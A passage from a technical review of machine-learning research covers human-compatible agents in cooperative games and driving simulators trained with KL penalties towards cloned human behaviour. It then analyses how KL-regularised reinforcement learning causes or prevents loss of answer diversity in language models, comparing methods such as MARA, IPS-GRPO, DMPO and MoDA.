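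Zhang and colleagues also measured how much partners differed from each other. They subtracted the average entropy of the individual policies from the entropy of the average policy, which excludes the randomness within each agent. The maximum-entropy population averaged 0.34 across five kitchens, slightly more than the 0.30 for the partners in Zhang and colleagues' own method. But in one kitchen, two of the population's eight agents had a divergence of only 0.005, so they were almost identical. More varied partners therefore did not guarantee better play with people, and training in many kitchens may have helped more.

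An agent may also need to work out what kind of partner it has. In *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025), which collected data from 119 participants, an agent that modelled its partner's strategy scored significantly higher with people than a best response to a population.

It is unclear how well varied partners can replace human data in games with many possible conventions. In the five-box game, five partners could represent at most five of the 120 codes. Hu and colleagues report that most Hanabi agents without human data score around 16 points with a human clone, compared with about 23 for piKL3 and the ordinary best response. They don't consider this a fair comparison, because their own agents learned from human data.

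Simulated partners are also an uncertain test of how well agents will play with people. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) found that agents trained with two population methods did worse when a different procedure generated their partners. Its planned human study will check whether agents rank the same with people as they do with simulated partners.

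### A comparison in a herding game

Bin Kamruddin, Lam and colleagues compared three ways of choosing targets in a cattle-herding game in *A Comparison of Heuristic, Human-Sensitive, and Self-Play DRL Policies* (November 2026). Sixty-two students each worked with one type of agent to drive three to five virtual cows into a circle. One agent followed rules based on how people choose cows. Another learned by self-play, and a third learned by practising with the rule-based agent. All three moved in the same way once they had chosen a cow.

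The researchers compared the agents' behaviour with recordings of pairs of people. The rule-based agent was the most human-like, and the self-play agent was the least. With five cows, on a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the rule-based agent's choices scored 0.029 higher than those of the agent that had practised with it and 0.060 higher than those of the self-play agent. For similarity of movement, the differences were 0.069 and 0.118, respectively. These differences are statistically significant but small, and the comparison favours the rule-based agent because its rules come from human behaviour.

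The type of partner had little effect on how the students behaved. The only significant difference was in their choices with five cows, which were more typical when they played with the rule-based agent than with the agent that had practised with the rule-based one. The study reported similarity to human behaviour rather than how quickly the teams finished, so it does not show which agent was the most useful partner.

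Training with a human-like partner made the learned agent more human-like than self-play did, but still less human-like than the partner. The agent earned reward only for herding cows quickly and keeping them contained, so it had no direct incentive to choose cows as a person would. The study cannot show whether a KL penalty for departing from human choices would have closed the gap, because neither learned agent had one.

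## Driving agents trained with a small amount of human data

Much like the Diplomacy and Hanabi researchers, Cornelisse and colleagues trained simulated cars by self-play with a penalty for departing from a policy cloned from human behaviour. With a policy cloned from only 30 minutes of driving, the cars caused a third as many collisions with recorded human traffic as cars trained without the penalty. They also drove more slowly, and their crashes were less severe. But they left the road more often, and a model trained purely by imitation still scored higher on a standard measure of realism.

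### Training with the anchor

The recordings come from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of nine-second traffic scenes captured by sensors on Waymo's cars. The researchers cloned only the behaviour of those cars' expert drivers, because the sensors track other vehicles less accurately. They used the car's successive positions to calculate an action for every tenth of a second, made up of how far the car moved forwards and sideways and how much it turned. They trained four anchors, on 67 scenes (about 10 minutes of driving), 200 (about 30 minutes), 1,200 (about 3 hours) and 12,000 (about 30 hours).

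They then froze the anchor and trained a new agent from scratch by self-play. The agent earns +1 for coming within two metres of its goal and −1 for colliding or leaving the road. It earns nothing for comfort, lane-keeping or a safe distance. Training also minimises

λ × the average of KL( π₀ ‖ π ) over the situations the agent reaches

with λ fixed at 0.075. This is the reversed penalty. The situations come from the agent's own driving, so the penalty also applies in places where the recordings gave the anchor little to learn from. Training lasted 20 billion steps, equivalent to 63 years of driving, and took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

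### Results with replayed traffic

For the main test, the agent drove one car in each of 10,000 new scenes while all other road users repeated their recorded movements. A collision counted as the agent's fault if the other vehicle was in front and the agent was moving towards it. A clean arrival meant reaching the goal without any collision and without leaving the road. The researchers compared their agents with SMART, an imitation model that predicts traffic movements much as a language model predicts tokens.

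| Agent | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road | Clean arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, no anchor | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| Self-play, 10-minute anchor | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| Self-play, 30-minute anchor | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| Self-play, 3-hour anchor | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| Self-play, 30-hour anchor | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 97.6% |
| SMART, 30 minutes of data | 12.5% | 17.9% | 16.8% | 37.9% |
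| SMART, 52 days of data | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

The anchored agent, trained on 30 minutes of data, caused fewer than half as many collisions as SMART, which was trained on 2,500 times as much. The comparison in the last column is less fair, because SMART predicts movements from the map and the traffic so far, without being given a destination.

The 30-minute anchor hardly changed the share of clean arrivals, because the agent collided less often but left the road more often. The anchor's main benefits are therefore in how the agent drives and what kinds of accident it has.

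The 10-minute anchor reduced at-fault collisions, but collisions that were not the agent's fault rose from 0.6% to 2.5%, which raised the total from 2.7% to 3.9%. One possible reason is that anchored cars drive more slowly, and replayed cars behind them cannot brake in response. The 10-minute anchor also predicted human driving much less accurately than the 30-minute anchor, with a loss of 15.7 on new recordings compared with 5.3. It therefore probably gave almost no probability to many ordinary human actions.

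### How much human data the anchor needs

Most of the benefit came from the first 30 minutes of data. At-fault collision rates were about the same with 30 minutes, 3 hours and 30 hours, given margins of error of 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points. Total collisions and departures from the road fell slightly with more data.

Cornelisse and colleagues tested whether a small sample might be enough simply because the recordings are all alike. They trained SMART on the same subsets, and its at-fault rate fell from 12.5% with 30 minutes of data to 3.3% with 30 hours, so the extra recordings did contain information useful for imitation. The result doesn't show that half an hour would be enough for driving in snow or in a country with different driving habits.

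The method also uses recordings beyond the 30 minutes of demonstrations. Self-play takes its maps, starting positions and goals from recorded scenes, where each goal is the last place the recorded vehicle reached. The best agents practised on 50,000 scenes, which come from 125 hours of recordings. With the 30-minute anchor, the at-fault rate was 14% when self-play used 10 scenes and 0.7% when it used 50,000. The variety of scenes therefore mattered far more than additional hours of demonstrations. Maps, starting positions and goals are cheaper to collect than demonstrations, but the method still needs much more than half an hour of recorded traffic.

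### How an agent can outperform its anchor

When the 30-minute anchor controls the car by itself, it reaches the goal cleanly in only 37% of scenes with replayed traffic, compared with 97% for the agent trained with it. Self-play without an anchor also achieves 97%, so most of the agent's competence comes from the reward and self-play. The anchor mainly influences choices that the reward does not determine.

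The formula for the reversed penalty shows how this can happen. Suppose a lorry has stopped ahead, and the clone brakes 60% of the time and carries on 40% of the time. If the expected total reward is 0.5 for braking and −1 for carrying on, the best policy with a penalty weight of 0.075 carries on only 1.9% of the time, because the large difference in reward outweighs the clone's mistakes. Now suppose the car can stop either half a metre or two metres behind the lorry for the same reward. The best policy then chooses each distance exactly as often as the clone does, so it keeps the human habits that don't affect the reward.

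Real training only approximates this solution. Cornelisse and colleagues acknowledge they don't know exactly how the correction happens or how good the anchor has to be.

Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) had earlier found the same kind of correction in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*. They also used a 30-minute anchor and the reversed penalty, but trained on only 200 scenes. Agents received a reward of +1 for reaching the goal. There was no explicit penalty for a crash, but a crash removed the car and so ended its chance of a reward. When they replayed the recorded drivers' actions in their simulator, more than 12% of the cars left the road, partly because the recordings contain errors. The trained agents left the road in only 2–4% of cases, so they had learned to ignore many of the bad actions.

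They did not ignore all of them. Stronger penalties led to more departures from the road, which Cornelisse and Vinitsky attribute to the agents copying some of the anchor's poor actions. This may also explain the higher off-road rates in the 2026 study. The 2024 results on 10,000 new scenes with replayed traffic were:

| Agent | Reached the goal | Collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 44.0% | 14.4% | 19.1% |
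| Self-play, no anchor | 67.4% | 27.3% | 7.0% |
| Self-play with anchor | 76.3% | 14.7% | 9.3% |

Regularising the agent towards the behaviour-cloned policy nearly halved collisions, but only to the level of that policy. The 93% success rate and 3% collision rate in the paper's abstract were measured in the training scenes, with copies of the agent driving every car.

The collision rate for self-play without an anchor fell from 27.3% in the first study to 2.7% in the second. The comparison is rough because the simulators differ, but it suggests that more scenes, more training and a penalty for crashing improved safety far more than the anchor did.

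### Speed and the severity of collisions

The unanchored agent in the 2026 study drives very fast because its algorithm discounts later rewards by 1% per step. It finishes a trip in 38 steps on average, or 3.8 seconds, while the agent with an anchor takes 64. At the start of the trip, a reward 38 steps away is worth 0.68 of its full value, and one 64 steps away is worth 0.53. The anchor's penalty is therefore strong enough to make the agent accept a noticeably lower discounted reward to drive at a more human pace.

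The anchored agent still does not match people's timing. Its average error is 5.6 metres along the direction of travel (13.3 without an anchor) and 1.3 metres sideways (2.4 without an anchor). In the researchers' videos, anchored cars keep a greater distance, yield at intersections and avoid cutting in, while unanchored cars often swerve around the replayed traffic.

Slower driving probably also makes crashes less severe. The researchers measured severity by how much the impact changed the agent's velocity. The risk of serious injury rises substantially when this change exceeds 15 mph, which happened in 23.3% of at-fault collisions without an anchor and 2.0% (only about one collision) with one. The largest change fell from 14.8 to 7.4 metres per second with the anchor.

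The published averages differ much less, at 2.1 metres per second without an anchor and 1.8 with one. But the average without an anchor is too low to fit the published shares, which imply at least 2.6, so the two sets of figures may describe different samples. There is good evidence that severe crashes became rarer, but their exact frequency is uncertain.

### The hardest scenes and traffic that reacts

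Cornelisse and colleagues also selected the 200 test scenes in which the recorded car's path crossed other paths most often, and ran each ten times. They tested the self-play agents with replayed traffic and with cars that follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that adjusts a car's speed to its distance from the vehicle ahead. The table shows at-fault collisions for self-play agents trained on 50,000 scenes and for SMART.

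| Agent | Replayed traffic | Rule-based traffic that reacts |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play, no anchor | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| Self-play, 30-minute anchor | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| Self-play, 30-hour anchor | 2.1% | 2.2% |
| SMART, 52 days of data | 2.7% | – |

The standard errors are 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points. The paper's text states that the anchored agents keep the same lead as in ordinary scenes, but with 30 minutes of data the lead over SMART almost disappears.

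The anchor also helps less when the traffic can react. Among agents trained on 10,000 scenes instead of 50,000, those with the 30-minute anchor had an at-fault rate of 3.5% in rule-based traffic, no better than the 3.2% for those without an anchor.

Replayed cars don't react to an agent, so they can't be used to test whether it can negotiate with another driver over who goes first. A replayed car won't brake for an agent that has already entered the junction, or use a gap that the agent leaves for it. An agent can therefore be penalised for a manoeuvre that a real driver would have accommodated. It can also score well by treating other cars as moving obstacles.

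In the 2026 study, agents trained directly with replayed traffic had an at-fault rate of 0.2–0.3% in the replay test, lower than that of any anchored self-play agent. When copies of the replay-trained agents drove together, their rate rose to 0.8–1.2%. A low collision rate with replayed drivers is therefore weak evidence that an agent can coordinate with drivers who respond.

The rule-based cars do respond, but they follow a fixed formula and may not behave like people. Neither study tested its agents with people. Cornelisse and Vinitsky suggest having people drive alongside the agents in virtual reality.

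### Realism scores and a larger reference model

The usual measure of realism comes from the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. For each scene, a model generates 32 versions of the next eight seconds. The score reflects how probable the real events were under those versions, for features such as speed, distance to other vehicles and whether vehicles leave the road.

Self-play without an anchor scored 0.680 in the 2026 study, and the 30-minute anchor raised this to 0.725. More human data did not raise the score further, which Cornelisse and colleagues attribute to the quality of their clones. SMART, trained on 52 days of data, scored highest at 0.755.

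Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025), in *SPACeR*, used a stronger anchor, CAT-K, which is a version of SMART that its developers had trained further by letting it drive in simulation. CAT-K receives the whole scene as input, while the agent observes only its surroundings. Training penalises the divergence between the agent and CAT-K in the usual direction, and can also reward the agent for actions to which CAT-K assigns high probability.

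| Agent | Realism, vehicles |
|---|---|
| Self-play, no anchor | 0.710 |
| Self-play with a small cloned anchor | 0.716 |
| SPACeR | 0.741 |
| SMART | 0.720 |
| CAT-K | 0.766 |

SPACeR's agent was less realistic than CAT-K but about 50 times smaller and ten times faster, which matters for simulating heavy traffic. It also collided and left the road less often. The improvement over plain self-play was larger for pedestrians and cyclists, whose realism rose from 0.648 to 0.729.

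A better anchor model may not be the main reason for SPACeR's success. When Chang and colleagues used a much smaller reference model that scored 0.636, the agent trained with it still scored 0.732. SPACeR's anchor also receives more information about the scene than the small clone does, and the experiments do not separate the effect of this advantage from that of its other features.

Another experiment helps to explain why the KL penalty works better than a simple reward for typical actions. Realism was 0.70 with the task reward alone, 0.69 with an added reward for the action's log-probability under the reference model, and 0.73 with the KL penalty instead. Rewarding probability alone favours the single most typical action, and the policy's entropy fell. The KL penalty also includes an entropy bonus, so the agent kept more of the variety in human driving. With the penalty in place, removing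 the reward for reaching the goal did not make the agent less realistic.

Realism scores can also be misleading. Chang and colleagues describe a recorded car that turned into a car park. Their agent drove straight on without leaving the road, which was reasonable, but it scored low on the map-related part of the measure because it didn't match the recorded driver. When sensor errors make recorded cars appear to collide, agents score higher if they repeat the collision. SMART's higher score therefore shows that its movements resemble the recordings more closely, but not that it drives more safely or is easier to share a road with.

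### Self-play with no human data

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) used GIGAFLOW to train agents without human driving data. The agents drove 1.6 billion kilometres in training, using about 50 times as many steps as those of Cornelisse and colleagues. The nine reward terms include lane-keeping, comfort, reversing and stopping at red lights, so the designers supplied some of the conventions that an anchor policy would learn from recordings of human driving.

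GIGAFLOW creates variety by giving cars different rewards. Most of the reward weights vary at random from car to car, and each car's network receives that car's reward weights as input. Some cars drive cautiously, others run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. The cars can't see each other's reward weights, so each one has to cope with unpredictable neighbours. After training, a designer can choose a driving style by setting the reward weights.

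The resulting agent beat earlier specialised systems on three driving benchmarks. In a simulation where every car used cautious settings, it averaged more than three million kilometres between incidents. That is strong evidence that self-play can produce safe driving among copies of the same agent, but it doesn't show how the agent would drive among people.

GIGAFLOW scored 0.62 for realism on the 2023 version of the Waymo measure, on which human recordings score 0.72 and a policy that never moves scores 0.50. These scores are not comparable with the more recent ones above, but they suggest that GIGAFLOW's driving was recognisably human in some respects and clearly different in others. For example, it did much worse on speed than on collisions.

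Researchers disagree about how much design work this approach takes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call their reward function minimalistic, while Cornelisse and colleagues consider such reward engineering brittle and labour-intensive. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports an attempt to reproduce GIGAFLOW with open software. It confirmed that varying the rewards produces the intended range of driving styles, but its agents did not match GIGAFLOW's performance. *SHRED* (2026) applies the approach to cars, cyclists and pedestrians trained together, with separate rewards and ways of moving for each type.

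Cornelisse and colleagues compared their anchored agents with self-play that used only their own simple reward, so it is unclear whether half an hour of recordings can replace GIGAFLOW's additional reward terms, or whether combining the two would work better than either alone.

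## When the penalty preserves diversity and when it does not

In the SPACeR driving experiments, a KL penalty preserved more of the variety in human driving than a reward for typical actions did. In theory, the penalty keeps equally rewarded behaviours in the same proportions as in the base policy, so it preserves variety the base already has but adds none. But small differences in reward can override those proportions, and training often produces less variety than the theory predicts.

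### What the entropy bonus promised

Soft Q-learning (Haarnoja et al., 2017) adds an entropy bonus so that the policy keeps using every good way of doing a task. If two routes to a goal earn the same reward, the best policy takes each half the time.

The even split depends on the routes being equally good. Suppose one route gives a reward of 1 and the other 0.9. The best policy then takes the second route 27% of the time if the weight on entropy is 0.1, but only 0.005% of the time if the weight is 0.01.

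### How the ratio between two answers changes

GX-Chen and colleagues worked out when the tilted policy is varied and when it is not. For any two answers a and b to the same question, the formula for the tilted policy gives

log( π⋆(a) / π⋆(b) ) = log( π₀(a) / π₀(b) ) + ( r(a) − r(b) )/β

The factor Z divides both probabilities, so it cancels.

If the two answers earn the same reward, the last term is zero and the ratio of their probabilities stays as it was in the base for any β. Suppose a language model has three correct answers to a question, with base probabilities of 30%, 2% and 0.1%, and is wrong the rest of the time. Correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0. As β shrinks towards zero, the wrong answers disappear and the probabilities of the correct ones approach 93.5%, 6.2% and 0.3%. The most common is still 15 times as likely as the next. A weaker penalty therefore removes errors without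 making rare correct answers more likely relative to common ones. The same is true of the reversed penalty.

GX-Chen and colleagues regard this as a failure because they want every good answer to be likely. With a human anchor, the designer may want this result. If waiting and edging forward are equally good at the junction, an agent that used them equally often would be more varied but less human-like than one that kept people's ratio of 14 to 5.

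If the base model gives both answers the same probability, only their rewards matter. With β at 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the higher-reward answer e^100 (about 2.7 × 10^43) times as likely as the other. Their probabilities stay within a factor of two only if their rewards differ by less than about 0.0007. A learned reward model is unlikely to be that precise, so its errors could easily determine which answer gets nearly all the probability. An entropy bonus with the same weight has the same effect.

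The direction of the penalty matters a great deal. With the same numbers and the reversed penalty, the better answer is only about 200 times as likely. The abstract of the 2025 paper played down the choice of direction. The revised abstract, in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), lists the type of penalty among the factors that determine the best policy. It also replaces "unimodal" with the statement that probability tends to concentrate on a single high-reward region.

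When two answers differ in both reward and base probability, the rule given earlier for choosing β shows where the preference switches from one to the other. In a simulation with 100 possible tokens, one group of tokens earned 0.75 and another earned 1. The log-probability of a token under the base was −4.05 in the first group and −5.95 in the second, so the base favoured the first by 6.7 to 1. The two are equally likely when β is

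(1 − 0.75) / (5.95 − 4.05) ≈ 0.132

In the simulation, the trained policy's preference did switch between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

| β | Probability of a higher-reward token relative to a more common one |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.15 | 0.79 |
| 0.132 | 1 |
| 0.10 | 1.8 |
| 0.01 | about 10 billion |

The two probabilities stay within a factor of three of each other only when β is between about 0.08 and 0.31. With three or more options that differ in this way, usually no single β makes them all equally likely.

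### Proofs that the penalty prevents collapse

This analysis seems to contradict some proofs that the penalty prevents mode collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), for example, concludes that the policy cannot collapse onto a few actions.

The proof relies on the tilted policy keeping some probability on every action the base policy allows. An answer with a probability of 10^−43 meets that condition, but nobody would see the model produce it. GX-Chen and colleagues define diversity more strictly, requiring all high-reward answers to have a high probability. Both results are correct, but only the stricter definition describes the variety a user would see in the model's answers.

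### Choosing between one and two

GX-Chen and colleagues tested their analysis by asking Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to pick 1 or 2 at random. Either number earned a reward of 1 if the model wrote it in the right format, and anything else earned 0. They repeated the training with several values of β and random seeds. With the ordinary penalty, all but one run ended with the model giving a single answer, usually 1, which the base model already preferred.

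That is more collapse than the formula predicts. Both numbers earn the same reward, so the best policy produces them in the same ratio as the base. A base that favours 1 would make 2 less common but would not eliminate it. The formula also cannot explain why some runs settled on 2. The experiment is good evidence that ordinary training collapses, but it suggests that both the training process and the objective contribute.

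The objective does little to prevent this. As shown earlier, a policy's score falls short of the best possible score by β times its divergence from the tilted policy. If the tilted policy chose each number half the time, a policy that always answered 1 would lose β log 2. This loss is 0.02 when β is 0.03 and 0.0007 when β is 0.001. Random variation during training can easily outweigh such a small loss.

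### How training loses variety

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the problem to a feedback loop. A model that learns from its own samples gets more practice with the answers it already gives often. In their simplified setting, the model has one adjustable score per answer and follows the exact gradient of expected reward. The logarithm of the ratio between answers a and b then changes at a rate of

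p(a) A(a) − p(b) A(b)

where p is an answer's current probability and A is its reward minus the average reward.

Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 60% and 20%, and the other 20% of answers are wrong. If correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong answers earn 0, the average reward is 0.8, so the advantage A is 0.2 for both correct answers. Multiplying each answer's probability by A gives 0.12 and 0.04, so the more common answer's lead grows even though both earn the same reward.

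The theorem by Sinha and colleagues covers only expected reward by itself, although they call collapse inevitable even with an entropy bonus or a KL penalty. Adding a penalty changes the objective, and following the new objective's exact gradient leads to the tilted policy. Even without a penalty, the loop slows when correct answers earn equal rewards, because A approaches zero once almost every answer is correct.

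Random noise can reduce variety without any such loop. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, consider a model that repeatedly trains on samples of its own output. Each update moves the probabilities slightly towards whatever the model sampled, although the average change is almost zero. Suppose two answers are equally likely and an update shifts the split to 60/40, with an equal chance of favouring either one. The average probabilities are still 50/50, but the entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.673 nats whichever answer is favoured, and these losses accumulate over many updates.

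They prove that entropy falls on average if it is concave along each possible update. They also tried the opposite training signal, a reward of −1 for every sample. Their theory predicts that average entropy still falls under this signal, through rare but large drops, even though the signal penalises common answers most often, which might be expected to increase variety. They observed such drops in the experiment. Noise may therefore explain part of the collapse that the feedback loop does not.

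### Evidence that the penalty preserves variety

A strong enough penalty can counteract these effects. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) trained a very small language model to find paths through a network of 100 points. The model first learned from ten random-walk paths for each pair of start and end points. It then practised on the same pairs, with a reward of 1 for any valid path and 0 otherwise. The paper measured variety by counting the different correct paths in 100 attempts at the same pair.

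Without a KL penalty, the model reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs, but the variety of its paths then kept falling until it produced only one per pair. As this happened, its accuracy on new pairs declined. With the penalty, the model kept producing many paths but did not reach 100% accuracy on the training pairs. A stronger penalty gave more variety and lower accuracy.

The penalty has both effects because it keeps the model's probabilities close to the base's. If a useful step is rare in the base, the penalty makes it less likely to disappear but also stops it from becoming common. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is why studies disagree about the penalty, since it helps when the base model is already capable and hinders learning when the base is weak.

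The conditions favoured the penalty because random walks gave the base model plenty of variety to preserve, and all valid paths earned the same reward. The algorithm without the penalty was also unusually prone to collapse because it did not subtract the average reward, so it kept reinforcing whichever paths it sampled even when every path was correct. GRPO makes no reward-based update when all the answers in a group earn the same reward, so it may lose variety more slowly at that stage.

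Wang and colleagues also tested Q-learning, which estimates the value of each step instead of directly reinforcing whole paths. Its paths stayed varied because all valid next steps ended up with the same estimated value. This required a separate reward for each step, and accuracy fell to nearly zero when the only reward was for completing a valid path.

### Falling entropy and kinds of correct answer

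A model's entropy can fall without the model losing any correct answers. Huang and colleagues show that with right-or-wrong rewards, an ideal update multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor. The correct answers therefore keep their relative probabilities, while wrong answers become less likely.

Suppose a model spreads its probability equally over 20 answers, of which four are correct. Its entropy is 3.00 nats. If training removes the 16 wrong answers and leaves the four correct ones equally likely, entropy falls by more than half, to 1.39 nats, although the variety among correct answers is unchanged.

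Another common measure is pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, note that training with checkable answers often lowers pass@k while raising single-attempt accuracy. The tilted policy cannot cause this drop. With right-or-wrong rewards, it is at least as likely as the base to answer any given question correctly, so its pass@k is never lower than the base's. The drop must come from training that fails to reach the tilted policy.

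But pass@k does not measure how many different correct answers a model gives either, since a model that always gives the same correct answer scores 100%. Counting distinct correct answers, as Wang and colleagues did, tests diversity more directly.

The ordinary KL penalty also penalises gains in accuracy. If a model goes from 10% to 90% correct without changing the relative probabilities of its correct answers or of its wrong ones, its KL divergence from the base model is 1.76 nats. Huang and colleagues propose a conditional KL penalty to limit drift in the relative probabilities of correct answers. They report that it preserves variety among those answers and restricts gains in reward less than the ordinary penalty.

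### Making good answers equally likely

GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the reward so that the tilted policy itself becomes more varied. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), first sets a threshold for a good answer. Among the good answers in the current batch, it picks the one that is most likely under the base, z. Every good answer a then receives the reward

r̄(a) = r(z) + β log( π₀(z) / π₀(a) )

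Other answers keep their original rewards. Substituting r̄ into the tilted policy gives every good answer the same weight, π₀(z) exp( r(z)/β ), because the extra reward exactly offsets a low base probability. In the earlier example, the answer with a base probability of 2% would get a reward of 1.27 instead of 1 when β is 0.1, and 1.003 when β is 0.001. These changes are small, as are the differences in reward that cause collapse.

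In the task of choosing 1 or 2, many policies trained with MARA learned the right format and still produced the two numbers almost equally often.

For a more realistic test, GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter chat model on real users' prompts, using a learned reward model. They then generated ten answers to each new prompt in a test set and scored them with a different reward model. RLOO is similar to the algorithm that MARA modifies.

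| Training | Reward on new prompts | Variety of wording | Difference in meaning | Distinct answers out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 1.17 | 0.41 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.50 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.51 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, usual penalty | 1.45 | 0.54 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, reversed penalty | 1.60 | 0.57 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA with the reversed penalty did best on reward, wording and distinct answers. But the standard errors in the last column are about 0.25, so MARA's improvement with the usual penalty is too small to be convincing. Ordinary training hardly reduced the number of distinct answers, and MARA did not restore the base model's diversity in meaning.

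The gains were also modest in drug discovery, where a model writes molecules as strings of text. The reward combined predicted binding to a protein, general suitability as a drug, and whether a chemist could make the molecule. With 10,000 reward calculations, MARA found 6,834 different molecules that scored above 0.80, compared with 6,569 for REINVENT, a standard algorithm. MARA's molecules were no more varied in structure than REINVENT's. Results at other settings were mixed. On a harder version of the task, MARA found 5,635 molecules to REINVENT's 5,433 at one setting, but at another it found 5,353 to REINVENT's 5,544.

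MARA equalises the probabilities of individual texts rather than ideas, so an idea with 1,000 acceptable wordings becomes 100 times as likely as one with ten. Duplicated options cause the same problem.

### Other methods that change the target

Sinha and colleagues remove the advantage of common answers by dividing each answer's reward by its current probability. In their simplified setting, each answer's probability then converges to a value proportional to its reward. Their algorithm, IPS-GRPO, estimates the probabilities from a group of samples. If 12 of 16 samples give answer A, four give answer B, and both answers are correct with a reward of 1, the reward for each A sample becomes 1/0.75, or about 1.33, and the reward for each B sample becomes 1/0.25, or 4.

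They tested it on HypoSpace, a set of problems in which several hypotheses fit the same data. The table shows the share of valid hypotheses that each trained model found. Both methods included a KL penalty towards the original model.

| Type of problem | GRPO | IPS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 16% | 44% |
| Three-dimensional structures | 32% | 90% |
| Logical rules for genetics | 10% | 61% |

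These improvements are much larger than MARA's, but the tasks suit the method because the valid answers are few enough to count. The 44% also comes from the best of 15 combinations of settings, and the others ranged from 18% to 42%. IPS-GRPO also found more molecules than REINVENT, but this does not show that it is better than MARA, because REINVENT's own results differed between the two studies. On the harder task, REINVENT found one molecule scoring above 0.80 in this study and more than 5,000 in the MARA study, which allowed twice as many reward calculations.

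The method needs a rule for deciding when two texts give the same answer. Without one, every long text in a group would probably be unique, so all would have the same estimated probability and the correction would have no effect. Making each answer's probability proportional to its reward can also put most of the probability on mediocre answers. If one answer has a reward of 1 and 100 others have a reward of 0.1 each, the best answer gets only 9% of the probability.

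Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, blame the direction of the divergence instead. They argue that ordinary training reduces a divergence averaged over the policy's own answers, which tends to make the policy settle on one peak of the target. GX-Chen and colleagues counter that this tendency appears when a model is too simple to match the target, as when one Gaussian has to fit two peaks. A flexible model can match the whole target with either direction of the divergence, so they look for the cause in the target itself.

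*Beyond Mode Collapse* presents DMPO, which adds a second term to GRPO. Within each group of sampled answers, DMPO gives each answer a target share proportional to exp(reward/α), where α is a fixed number. It then penalises the squared difference between these target shares and the model's shares. On hard optimisation problems, such as finding short routes, DMPO's solutions scored 43.9% for quality, compared with 40.1% for GRPO's. When the problems were presented as images, the scores were 43.1% and 38.4%.

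Those scores measure how good the solutions are, so they are only indirect evidence of variety. DMPO also compares answers by their average log-probability per token. If one 100-token answer is 22,000 times as likely as another, their average log-probabilities differ by only 0.1, and DMPO treats the model's shares as 52% and 48%. The model can therefore match the target shares while the answers' actual frequencies remain very different. Because the comparison covers only sampled answers, the added term cannot directly restore an answer that the model has stopped producing.

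*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes mode-conditioned training, which makes variety depend on the prompt. The method, MoDA, adds a line such as "You are role 1" to the prompt, with six numbered roles. The model answers the same question in each role, and each answer earns a bonus for differing from the most similar of the other five. The bonus applies only if the answer meets a quality standard based on the original model's answers. Without a role in the prompt, the model gives a single answer as usual.

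When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, a model trained with MoDA gave 40 different shades, while the original model gave 18. On a set of open-ended prompts, the measured difference in meaning between its answers rose from 0.13 to 0.48, and its average accuracy on general tests rose from 63% to 73%. Giving the original model the roles without the training produced much less variety. Rewarding variety without the quality condition produced the most variety, but the accuracy of the role-based answers collapsed.

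MoDA's benefits varied by task. It barely increased variety when the task was to propose a new scientific paper. On another set of creative prompts, with step-by-step reasoning switched on, it greatly increased variety but lowered quality from 4.9 to 3.4.

The methods differ in what they would ideally do with several good answers and in what they need to know.

| Method | Ideal frequencies of good answers | What the designer has to supply |
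|---|---|---|
| MARA | Equal for every text above the threshold | A threshold for good answers |
| IPS-GRPO | Proportional to reward | A rule for when two answers are the same |
| DMPO | Proportional to exp(reward/α) within each group | A value for α |
| MoDA | None specified, but each role should differ from the others | A quality model and a measure of difference |

None of these methods is designed to match how often people give each good answer. For example, when asked for a well-known book that often appears in lists of the best, the original model in the MoDA study named *To Kill a Mockingbird* in all six samples. With MoDA, the six roles named six different books, including *The Night Fire* and *The Night Tiger*. These answers are more varied, but most people would probably not think of those two titles first.

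### When raters prefer familiar text

The preference data used to train a reward model can reduce variety further. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues, who introduced a prompting method called verbalized sampling, traced part of the loss of diversity to a bias in this data towards familiar text, a finding cited in *Forty Shades of Blue*. If raters choose the more familiar of two equally good answers, the reward model learns to reward familiarity as well as quality.

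The effect on the tilted policy follows from the ratio formula. Suppose the reward is an answer's true quality q(a) plus a bonus of α log π₀(a) for being typical of the base model. The tilted policy is then proportional to

π₀(a)^(1 + α/β) exp( q(a)/β )

The base probability now has an exponent greater than one, so common answers gain probability at the expense of rare ones. If two answers are equally good but one is twice as likely as the other under the base, setting α and β both to 0.1 gives an exponent of 2 and a ratio of 4 to 1. Lowering β to 0.01 raises the exponent to 11 and the ratio to 2,048 to 1.

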